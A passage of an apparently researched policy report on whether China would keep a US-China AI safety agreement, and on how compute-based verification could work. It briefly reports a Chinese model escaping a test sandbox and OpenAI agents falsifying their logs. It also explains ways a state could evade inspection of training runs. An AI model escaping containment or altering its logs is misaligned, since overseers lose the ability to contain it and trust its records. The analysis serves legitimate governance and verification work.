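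On 15 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control". He added that "no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own" and that the United Nations should play the main role, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

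A UN-centred system would give China more influence than a club of American allies would, and it could appeal to poorer countries that fear exclusion. It could also delay strict rules, because many more governments would have to agree. Beijing prefers the UN, but it has also dealt with Washington directly. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States, told a defence conference in Beijing in September that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation is growing.

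Beijing objects most strongly to restrictions imposed in the name of security. In his July speech, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. Chen wrote that countries ahead in AI may use national security as a reason to control technology and "monopolize" industry standards, according to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China.

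The Foreign Ministry responded similarly to Amodei's essay, which combined a slowdown with chip controls. The New Indian Express' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* quotes the ministry as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance.

These objections serve China's commercial interests, but they have some basis, since Washington does use national security to justify its chip controls. If China regards export controls as an AI safety risk, it could claim that Washington had broken the spirit of a safety agreement by tightening them, and suspend its own obligations. Negotiators could try to prevent this by adding a clause that trade restrictions do not excuse either side from its safety obligations, but Beijing would probably want something in return.

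### Signs that Beijing would refuse or cheat

#### The companies' silence

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI did not answer when Khanna asked them to join a slowdown. He wrote to them that each refusal would "strengthen the case for a binding and enforceable AI treaty", according to Prokerala.

The companies' silence is weak evidence about what Beijing would do. Without government approval, a Chinese executive who promised a foreign legislator to slow down would take a large personal and commercial risk. Chan told a Brookings Institution event in October that official talks matter because they give people in China a "green light from the top", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The companies might answer differently if Xi's government asked the questions.

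#### The rejection of a slowdown

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, said on Fox News that China had "already rejected" slowing down. He added that Washington could neither trust China nor check what it was doing, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

Sacks is right that Beijing has dismissed the calls to slow down, but it is less clear what kind of slowdown it has rejected. Zhao points out that the Foreign Ministry was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security, and that it did not take a position on any particular mechanism in its reply. Washington has not offered China a pause that would apply equally to both countries, because Trump opposes one.

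China might refuse an equal pause as well. Its companies are trying to catch up and may think they are close. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models scored about 3 percent below their American rivals on benchmark tests, compared with 15 percent early in the year. Benchmark scores can understate a gap, since a model can do well on standard tests and still be much worse at long, difficult work. But a government that believes its companies are about to catch up has a strong reason to reject a pause, or to sign one and keep working in secret.

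Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, wrote in National Review that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down", according to The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*. Her argument is stronger against a pause by the United States alone than against one that both countries would have to observe.

#### Open models with weaker safeguards

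CAISI, the U.S. government's testing body, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, and all the models it tested are now old. But the difference is too large for small choices in test design to explain.

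Researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. American models have done similar things, so the incident shows that China shares the problem, not that its developers are unusually careless.

TC260 acknowledges in its new framework that users can remove or bypass the safeguards of open models, and that developers cannot fix every copy. It also criticises closed models because they are hard for outsiders to audit. Beijing still lets its companies publish weights, which helps them win users abroad and makes them harder for Washington to isolate. Any agreement that restricted open models would require China to give up a successful commercial strategy.

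#### The suspended nuclear talks

In November 2023, American and Chinese officials held their first talks on nuclear arms control in nearly five years. On 17 July 2024, China suspended plans for another round because the United States had continued to sell weapons to Taiwan.

The talks had not produced an agreement, so the suspension did not break one. But it showed that Beijing would stop discussing a catastrophic risk to protest about something else. The Korea Times article argues for a similar reason that AI safety talks must be kept separate from economic disputes. Yet four months after the suspension, Xi agreed with Biden that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. Beijing had refused to continue talks that might have led to questions about its growing arsenal, but it was willing to make a general statement that required no disclosure.

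### China's record on earlier promises

#### Commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its companies. The agreement did not cover spying for military or political purposes. Xi made the promise under pressure. In 2014, the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and the Obama administration was preparing sanctions as he arrived in Washington.

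The hacking did fall. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that intrusions by groups it believed to be Chinese had dropped by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under tighter control. The promise probably reinforced a change already under way.

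China's compliance did not last. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men it accused of working with the Ministry of State Security. According to the indictment, their group had stolen data from more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing had less to gain from complying and Washington had already imposed many of the penalties it could have threatened.

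The agreement also had a loophole for military espionage. An aircraft engine design is useful to both an airline and an air force, so China could call stealing one military espionage. China could relabel research in the same way to get around a ban on recursive self-improvement.

#### The World Trade Organization

When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 11 December 2001, it accepted hundreds of detailed obligations. It made the tariff cuts it had promised, reducing its average tariff from 15.3 percent in 2001 to 9.8 percent by 2010. Any foreign exporter could see whether a customs officer was charging the right rate, and cheaper imports also helped Chinese manufacturers.

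China was much slower where an obligation threatened a favoured domestic company. It had promised to open its market for electronic card payments by December 2006, but it kept rules that protected the state-backed network UnionPay. The United States won a WTO case over this in 2012. American Express did not receive a licence to process domestic payments until June 2020, more than 13 years after the original deadline.

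Secrecy was another problem. WTO members must report their subsidies, but China did not report those of its local governments until 2016, 15 years after it joined. Local governments provide a large share of China's support for industry, so other countries could not tell how fully China was following the rules and could complain only about the subsidies they discovered.

Formal rulings did often change China's behaviour. After losing a WTO dispute over its limits on exports of rare earths, minerals essential for magnets and electronics, it abolished its export quotas in January 2015 and its export duties that May. In 2018, researchers at the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free trade, reviewed the completed WTO cases against China and found that it had almost always responded by opening its market to some extent. But a WTO case can take years, and the losing country usually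 pays nothing for the harm it did in the meantime. If a country broke an AI agreement by training a much more capable model, a ruling several years later would be useless.

China's compliance on rare earths lasted only until the next serious conflict. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. It cited national security, as Washington does for its chip controls.

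#### The 2020 trade deal

In January 2020, China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at its 2017 rate. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that it bought only 57 percent of the total it had committed to, and none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max made the target harder to reach, and many economists had thought it unrealistic from the start.

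China did better on the deal's technical rules for farm goods. In October 2020, the Trump administration said China had carried out at least 50 of 57 commitments, such as approving more American meat plants for export. The administration had reason to present its deal as a success shortly before an election, but outsiders could check many of these steps. A regulator could complete them with a signature, whereas the purchases depended on thousands of companies' decisions and on the economy.

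#### The banned gas CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, and the Montreal Protocol has banned almost all production of it since 2010. Global emissions should then have fallen steadily as the remaining gas leaked out of old foam.

In 2018, a team led by Stephen Montzka of the U.S. National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions had instead risen since 2012, probably because of new production in eastern Asia. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, using measurements from a South Korean island and a Japanese one and models of how the wind had carried the gas. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more each year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mostly from around the provinces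 of Shandong and Hebei. Meanwhile, foam makers in China had admitted to investigators from the nonprofit Environmental Investigation Agency that they used the gas because it was cheap.

Chinese officials at first questioned whether the illegal use they had found could explain such large emissions, but they also inspected factories, closed illegal production sites and promised better monitoring. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, no higher than before the increase, and global emissions had dropped sharply.

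The case is encouraging because outsiders detected the violation without entering China, and the violation then stopped. But illegal production went on for roughly five years before anyone announced it. Ending it was also easy for Beijing, since the culprits appear to have been private factories breaking Chinese law to save money. The government would find it much harder to stop a secret AI project it had ordered itself.

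#### The Spratly Islands

On the day he made the hacking pledge, Xi also said China did "not intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea where it was building artificial islands. Commercial satellites soon photographed hangars and gun positions there, and by 2018 American officials said China had installed missiles. China said its equipment there was defensive.

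This breach was easy to detect. The United States protested and withdrew China's invitation to a naval exercise but was not willing to risk a war over the islands, so China gained several military bases with few consequences.

### When China has complied, and when it has not

| Promise | How outsiders could detect a breach | Cost of a breach to China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End commercial hacking (2015) | Security companies and intelligence agencies, often months later | Threat of sanctions, weaker once the trade war began | Hacking fell, then resumed by 2018 |
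| Cut tariffs (2001) | Exporters saw the rates they paid | WTO cases and retaliation | China kept the promise by 2010 |
| Open card payments (by 2006) | Foreign companies could not get licences | A WTO case years later | More than 13 years late |
| Buy more American goods (2020) | Published trade figures | Little beyond existing tariffs | China bought 57 percent of the promised total |
| End CFC-11 production (by 2010) | Air monitoring in neighbouring countries | Embarrassment before nearly every government | Illegal production rose, then stopped after exposure |
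| Not militarise the Spratlys (2015) | Satellite photographs | Protests and minor penalties | China broke the promise by 2018 |

Six cases are too few to prove a rule, and none involved a technology that both governments consider decisive for their future power. They still suggest where an AI agreement would be more likely to hold.

China has complied best with precise obligations that outsiders could check. Detection was necessary but not sufficient, since everyone could see China's bases in the Spratlys and the purchases it failed to make. China also needed a reason to comply, and it had one when a breach threatened a benefit it still enjoyed, such as access to foreign markets or relief from sanctions. That reason was weaker when Washington had already taken the benefit away. This is a problem for supporters who want both an agreement and the tightest possible chip controls, because Washington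 can't threaten to impose restrictions that are already in force, although it could offer to relax them.

China's compliance also depends on who has to make the sacrifice. Beijing acted against small foam factories within about a year of their exposure, but it protected UnionPay for more than a decade and never gave up its island bases. Leading AI developers resemble UnionPay much more than the foam factories. China complied better, too, when the two countries were getting along and had more to lose from a quarrel. An agreement would therefore be safer if its obligations did not lapse automatically in a trade dispute or a crisis over Taiwan.

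Some parts of the American proposals would do much better by these measures than others. A rule against publishing the weights of models that fail a biological test would be easy to monitor, because a foreign laboratory could obtain any published weights and test the model the same day. Beijing would also have a selfish reason to obey, since an epidemic would harm China too, and the rule would not affect most models made by Chinese companies.

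Incident reports would be less reliable. China was slow to report its local subsidies, and a report about a dangerous model would be more embarrassing and harder for other countries to check. China would be most likely to report an incident that other countries were about to discover.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favours technical exchanges that do not immediately require either country to accept binding limits. At the Brookings event, he suggested work on testing for loss of control and building sandboxes that can contain a model. China would have little reason to cheat, because it could use the results itself. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, thinks the two countries see the risks too differently for arms control at this stage. He prefers to begin with standards, principles and guidelines.

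China would be least likely to keep an agreement on a long pause in frontier development. The pause would require China to hold back its most important companies when they may believe they are about to catch up, and the gain from cheating could be very large. Air monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan can't detect a training run, so China's compliance would depend on whether inspectors and intelligence agencies could find hidden computing quickly enough for Washington to respond.

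## How inspectors could check compliance

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement. Most rely on the fact that frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count and which are much harder to hide than software or ideas.

### What inspectors would have to establish

Depending on the agreement, inspectors might have to confirm that a developer tested the same model it later released, that nobody in the country carried out an undeclared training run, or that no laboratory was doing forbidden research.

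The tested model is the easiest to check, because inspectors know where to look. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and changing even one of a model's weights produces a different string. If the file at the testing laboratory and the file on the servers that customers use produce the same string, the files are the same. The developer would still have to prove that the servers were running that file, and matching strings would not show how good the test was.

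Ruling out an undeclared training run is harder, because inspectors would have to show that none had taken place anywhere in a large country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this problem into accounting for all the work done in known data centres and finding any data centres that a country has hidden.

Forbidden research is the hardest violation to rule out because it can look just like permitted research. In the earlier example, AI agents test 1,000 changes to a training program on small models. If each test used 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, no single test would be large enough to attract attention under any proposed limit. The chips would behave as they do in ordinary research, and the only violation might be that no person understood the changes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that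 nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements, while AI inspectors have no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome in advance.

### The size of a secret training run

How easily inspectors could find a secret training run depends mainly on how many chips it needs. If a run takes *C* operations, each chip performs *s* useful operations a second and the run lasts *T* seconds, the number of chips is

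*N* = *C* / (*s* × *T*)

Suppose each chip runs nonstop at 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice, and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days would then need about 160,000 chips and 225 megawatts (MW), roughly the average demand of 180,000 American homes. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days, about half the estimated computing used to train GPT-4, would need only about 2,900 chips and 4 MW.

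The limit negotiators choose therefore largely determines whether they can verify it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training runs above a certain size. Anthony Aguirre and a group led by Andrea Miotti each proposed a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a group led by Ananthi Al Ramiah proposed 10<sup>25</sup>, and MIRI proposed 10<sup>24</sup>. The table applies the same assumptions to a 100-day run at each limit.

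| Limit on training | Proposed by | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Aguirre; Miotti's group | 290,000 | 405 MW |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Al Ramiah's group | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | MIRI | 290 | 0.4 MW |

A country could use fewer chips by taking longer. If it spread the run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP over a year, it would need about 40,000 chips and 55 MW of power.

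### Satellites and electricity records

Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The chips for such a site fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where a row of cooling towers would look out of place. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single open-source project, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

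By this standard, satellites would find the 225 MW run if it were at a single site, but would probably miss the 4 MW run. A country could also divide the larger run among 23 sites of just under 10 MW each. Training across distant sites is less efficient today, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that this loss of efficiency will become small.

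Electricity records could help identify suspicious buildings. AI chips in constant use draw nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. However, Bitcoin mines, smelters and paper mills also have steady demand. Inspectors would need to get the records from power companies, and a cheating government could withhold or falsify them. A site with its own generators might not appear in the records at all.

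Satellite images reveal few secrets about a data centre beyond its location and size. Taking them requires no permission, and both countries already do it. But the images do not show whether the data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

### Chip registers

A chip register would record the serial number, owner and location of every advanced AI chip from manufacture to destruction. New chips would be fairly easy to register because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

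Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips but has identified the buildings for only 15 percent of them, according to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That is six times the number needed for the run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and more than 300 times the number needed for the run of 10<sup>25</sup>. They are probably scattered among many owners and countries, but a government would need to collect only a small share of them.

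Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They think a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic and put the threshold at 10,000, but even they say that nobody could rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government was deliberately hiding it.

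A register of AI chips would also fail if smugglers moved chips or a factory left some out of its records. China makes some of its own AI chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as records from foreign suppliers. The inspectors would learn how much computing power each company and government agency had, which both countries might want to keep secret.

No international register exists yet, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set one up in less than a year. In November the United States and nine partners agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings, so China would probably object to a register run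 only by Washington and its partners.

### Visits to declared data centres

Each country would declare its data centres and the chips inside them. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and check a random sample of serial numbers. They could also seal equipment and leave cameras to make sure nobody moved chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart say such inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them.

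Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If a share *f* of the declared chips is missing and inspectors look for *n* chips chosen at random, the chance of discovering that at least one is missing is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose a site declares 160,000 chips but has secretly sent 1,600, or 1 percent, elsewhere. Inspectors who tried to locate 300 of the declared chips, chosen at random, would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Such a small diversion would matter because 1,600 chips could complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about six months.

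A count shows where the chips are but not how they are being used. The simplest solution is to switch the chips off, which inspectors can confirm with a power meter. A less drastic option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips that exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with chips outside it. Each group could still run models that answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

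To find hidden sites, inspectors would also need the right to visit undeclared buildings at short notice. This is much more sensitive because a suspicious building might be a military base. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment now, so that later inspections would reveal less. Even an ordinary visit could expose a site's network design and security. The technology for these visits exists, but neither country has given the other the right to make them.

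### Repeating part of a training run

Inspectors could check what a declared training run did by repeating parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the code and data it used between them. It would give inspectors hashes of these records during training, so it could not secretly rewrite them later. The inspectors would choose some stretches of the run at random, repeat them on a computer both countries trusted, and check whether they got the same results.

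If the developer divided the run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP into 10,000 stretches and falsified 1 percent of them, inspectors would again need to check about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. But repeating those 300 stretches, or 3 percent of the run, would keep 4,300 chips busy for 100 days, so inspectors would need a sizeable data centre of their own.

Inspectors would also have to account for the rest of the site's computing. If a data centre could perform 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days and inspectors could explain 98 percent of it, the remaining 2 percent would be enough for a secret run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Power sensors might show how heavily the chips had been used, but they would have to be very accurate.

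Repeating a developer's calculations could fail as a check for other reasons. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors would have to accept small differences, which a developer might exploit to cheat. A developer might also design code and data that pass the check while doing something else. Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an unsolved problem.

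This method also needs access to the developer's most valuable secrets, including its weights, code and training data. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two countries would build and guard together. Its computers would run the agreed checks and release only the results, so neither country could see the other's data. No such centre exists, and the most advanced work is still on a small scale. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the British engineering company Amodo describes its own pilot, which uses one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo has an interest in promoting the technology. A successful trial on one rack also would not prove that the method worked on 160,000 chips that a government was trying to misuse.

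### Devices that report what chips are doing

#### Features inside the chip

Some AI chips can already run programs in a sealed mode and produce a signed statement of what they ran. The start-up Lucid Computing is developing software that would use this feature to answer narrow questions, such as whether a chip is training a model, without revealing anything else, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026).

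Inspectors could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to signals from servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. But anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could make another chip answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart think that existing chips are probably not secure enough to resist a determined government, and that a secure version is at least two years away.

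China may also distrust features built into American chips. In 2025 Chinese authorities rebuked Nvidia after members of Congress suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so Chinese officials could not rule out a hidden feature that let Washington shut down their data centres.

#### Devices outside the chip

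Inspectors could attach separate devices to the cables between chips to record a fingerprint of the data passing through them. The devices could use older, simpler chips, which the two countries could make together or take apart and examine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint all the data that enters or leaves a group of chips. Inspectors could later compare the fingerprints with the work the developer had declared. The method doesn't cover data centres that inspectors don't know about.

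If compliance-checking devices worked as intended, they would reveal little more than whether the developer had followed the rules. A badly designed device could copy the developer's model, so both sides would want to inspect the devices closely. Lucid is testing several mechanisms on servers with H100 chips while a government-funded team tries to defeat them. Amodo reports that this team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures.

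### Interviews and whistleblowers

An agreement could let inspectors interview researchers in private and require both governments to protect anyone who reported a violation. These measures are probably the best way to discover forbidden research, because employees may know things that cameras and sensors would not detect, such as why a laboratory is running an experiment and whether anyone understands the results.

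A violation is harder to keep secret when more people know about it. If each of them has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report that year is 18 percent when 20 people know and 87 percent when 200 do. The real chances could be much lower, because a government would choose loyal people for a secret project and might threaten their families.

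The main studies disagree on how much to rely on evidence from employees. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claims. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes close to ready but are unsure how well they would work. Harack and colleagues would use evidence from employees to support other methods and would not let an agreement depend on it. Their caution seems right for China, given its laws on state secrets. Employees might also disclose more than the agreement required, so the rules would have to limit what inspectors could ask.

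Written records could support what employees say. AI agents that do research leave logs, which inspectors could read to see who proposed a change and whether a person had examined it. Because some of OpenAI's agents falsified their logs in the Hugging Face incident, inspectors would need copies that neither the agents nor the developer could alter.

### Why compute limits become less useful

As training methods improve, a fixed limit on computing power weakens and violations become harder to detect. If training efficiency triples each year, as assumed earlier to test MIRI's limit, a developer could match the run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP after three years with about 6,000 chips and 8 MW of power. Satellites could easily have found the original run, but they might miss a building that houses the smaller one. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed further.

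Each time negotiators lowered the limit to keep up, the rules would cover more companies, universities and ordinary buildings. The limit would become harder to verify and more expensive to enforce.

A limit on initial training also doesn't cover further training, or the gains from letting a model work longer on each problem. A group could avoid a large initial run by starting with a published open-weight model and training it further. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, therefore sets a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on training after the initial stage. On the earlier assumptions, about 29 chips could do that much in 100 days. They would fit in four ordinary AI servers and use about 40 kilowatts. No satellite could find them, so inspectors would have to rely on a chip register and informants.

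Better training methods also give inspectors less time to respond to cheating. Suppose both countries pause and one of them hides 16,000 chips. At first, those chips would need about 900 days to complete a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If training became three times more efficient each year, then after two years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 100 days. Inspectors who needed six months to find the site would then arrive after the run had finished, though they would have been in time at the start of the pause.

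Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model in which computing power grows during a pause. Cheaper monitoring makes the agreement last longer. In one calculation, halving the cost of monitoring allows the pause to continue until about month 32. The month depends on the model's assumptions, but the result is a reason for negotiators to schedule reviews while there is still enough time to respond.

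### How soon the methods could be ready

Researchers disagree more about when countries could rely on these methods than about how the methods work. Harack and colleagues conclude that countries couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart say most of the technology needs years of development, but they think countries could verify many agreements soon if they gave inspectors enough physical access.

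Harack and colleagues assume that military and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work they won't show a rival, so checking compliance requires technology that doesn't expose that work. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are worried enough to open their data centres. If neither government is that worried, the longer estimate is more realistic. Scher helped to write both reports, so they are less independent than they look.

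Researchers also disagree about how soon particular devices could be ready. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install equipment outside the chips in as little as several months. Scher and Thiergart expect one such device to take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. Baker and colleagues give no date, but warn that a country could probably get around devices both inside and outside the chips until researchers solve a long list of problems. They therefore propose using six largely independent methods, so that a country would have to defeat all of them at once.

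In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues say that the available methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The paper is encouraging mainly because Chinese and Western researchers wrote it together. Each country would be more likely to trust equipment that its own experts had helped to design.

A pause might be possible before the devices are ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) argues that a pause today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres reopen. He says he is not an expert, but Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a complete shutdown as the fallback when inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing. A shutdown would be extremely expensive because many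 of the same chips run products that people use every day, so better verification could make a pause much cheaper.

Even with more research, governments would have to decide how much doubt about compliance to accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Closer inspection gives a country more confidence that its rival is complying but exposes more of the rival's secrets. Restricting what inspectors see protects those secrets but leaves more doubt, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand still closer inspection.

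An article in War on the Rocks considers an agreement that sets no limit on training. Each country would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and allow the other to monitor it. Neither would have to stop training, so both would have less reason to cheat. The arrangement would still fail if one country believed a secret lead could give it a permanent advantage.

The governments have not publicly discussed anything this ambitious. Free Times reported in June that the U.S. government did not think verification tools were mature enough for a treaty. Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress want Washington to speed up development of these tools now, so that a future president would have the option of a treaty.

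### Who could inspect

No organisation has the right to inspect frontier AI laboratories in both the United States and China. The organisations that could do this differ in what they already have access to and in whether both governments would trust them.

| Candidate | Access today | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | American models that companies submit voluntarily | No right of access to Chinese laboratories |
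| Chinese regulators | Training data and algorithms behind public services in China | No right of access to American laboratories |
| Evaluators placed inside laboratories | Depends on the company; Amodei proposes the access of an employee | No equivalent role in China |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Some unreleased American models; published Chinese ones | Beijing may see it as an American ally |
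| The international network of safety institutes | Only what its members can obtain | China was not a founding member |
| A new international agency | None | Both countries would have to create it and admit its inspectors |
| Intelligence agencies | Whatever they can collect without permission | They may be unable to reveal how they know |

Joint inspection teams from the two governments would be the most direct solution. Each country would trust its own inspectors, and neither would have to wait for an international body. But these inspectors would be the most likely to spy.

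An evaluator inside the laboratory would see far more than a visiting inspector. The Indian Express says the evaluator could test a model during training and find out whether it had crossed a danger threshold. China would have to change its rules to offer the same access, and the evaluators would need permission to share at least their conclusions with the other country.

Britain's institute has the technical skill and the trust of at least one leading American company. According to tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. That access might make Beijing more suspicious, since Anthropic refused to give the same model to a Chinese institute.

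*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends that, above a computing threshold, an international network of safety institutes oversee audits of AI models and of their developers' information security and management. This approach would use experts who already test AI, but it would work for a U.S.-China agreement only if China joined the network on equal terms.

Another possibility is an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) examines how each of the IAEA's methods could be applied to AI. Such an agency could employ inspectors from neutral countries and apply the same rules to both sides, but it would take time to set up. China would probably prefer it to be linked to the United Nations. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board has published a brief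 on verifying frontier AI, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. Trump's opposition to "globalist" regulation makes American consent unlikely while he is president.

A looser arrangement could start sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses the Financial Action Task Force, whose members, including the United States and China, adopt common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance without a formal treaty. Reviewers of AI rules could examine whether each country had suitable laws and enforced them, without handling a model's weights. But they would be unlikely to discover a secret project run by the government itself.

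## What nuclear and biological arms control shows

Supporters of an agreement with China often point out that the United States signed arms control treaties with the Soviet Union, which it trusted no more than it trusts China today. Several of those treaties limited weapons for years, but the Soviet Union secretly broke one that had no inspections. AI has only some of the features that made the successful treaties possible.

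### The argument from the Cold War

Sanders makes the argument more often than any other legislator. In a statement of 11 May, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he asked Trump and Xi to follow the example of Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The fullest version comes from Sanders, in *Yes, we must hit the pause button on AI*, and runs roughly as follows:

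1. The United States and the Soviet Union had very different political and economic systems.
2. Both leaders nevertheless understood that a nuclear war would benefit no one.
3. They therefore found a way to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons.
4. AI that escaped human control would not benefit the United States or China either.
5. Trump and Xi can therefore negotiate limits on AI and, because human survival is at stake, they must.

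When a reporter asked who would make the two countries keep such a deal, Sanders replied that Reagan and Gorbachev had not trusted each other either, according to TMZ's *Sen. Bernie Sanders We Need to Stop the A.I. Arms Race!!!* (2026).

Liccardo concludes only that Washington should talk to Beijing as it once talked to Moscow, IANS reported. In remarks transcribed by Grabien, Casar instead cites nuclear nonproliferation, the effort to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

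The history shows that rivals can make a deal without first trusting each other, but it does not show that a shared fear is enough to produce one. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examined three arms rivalries that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Most attempts to limit those rivalries failed, even where both sides would have saved money.

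### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters instead of telephones, so each side could write in its own language and the other had time to translate.

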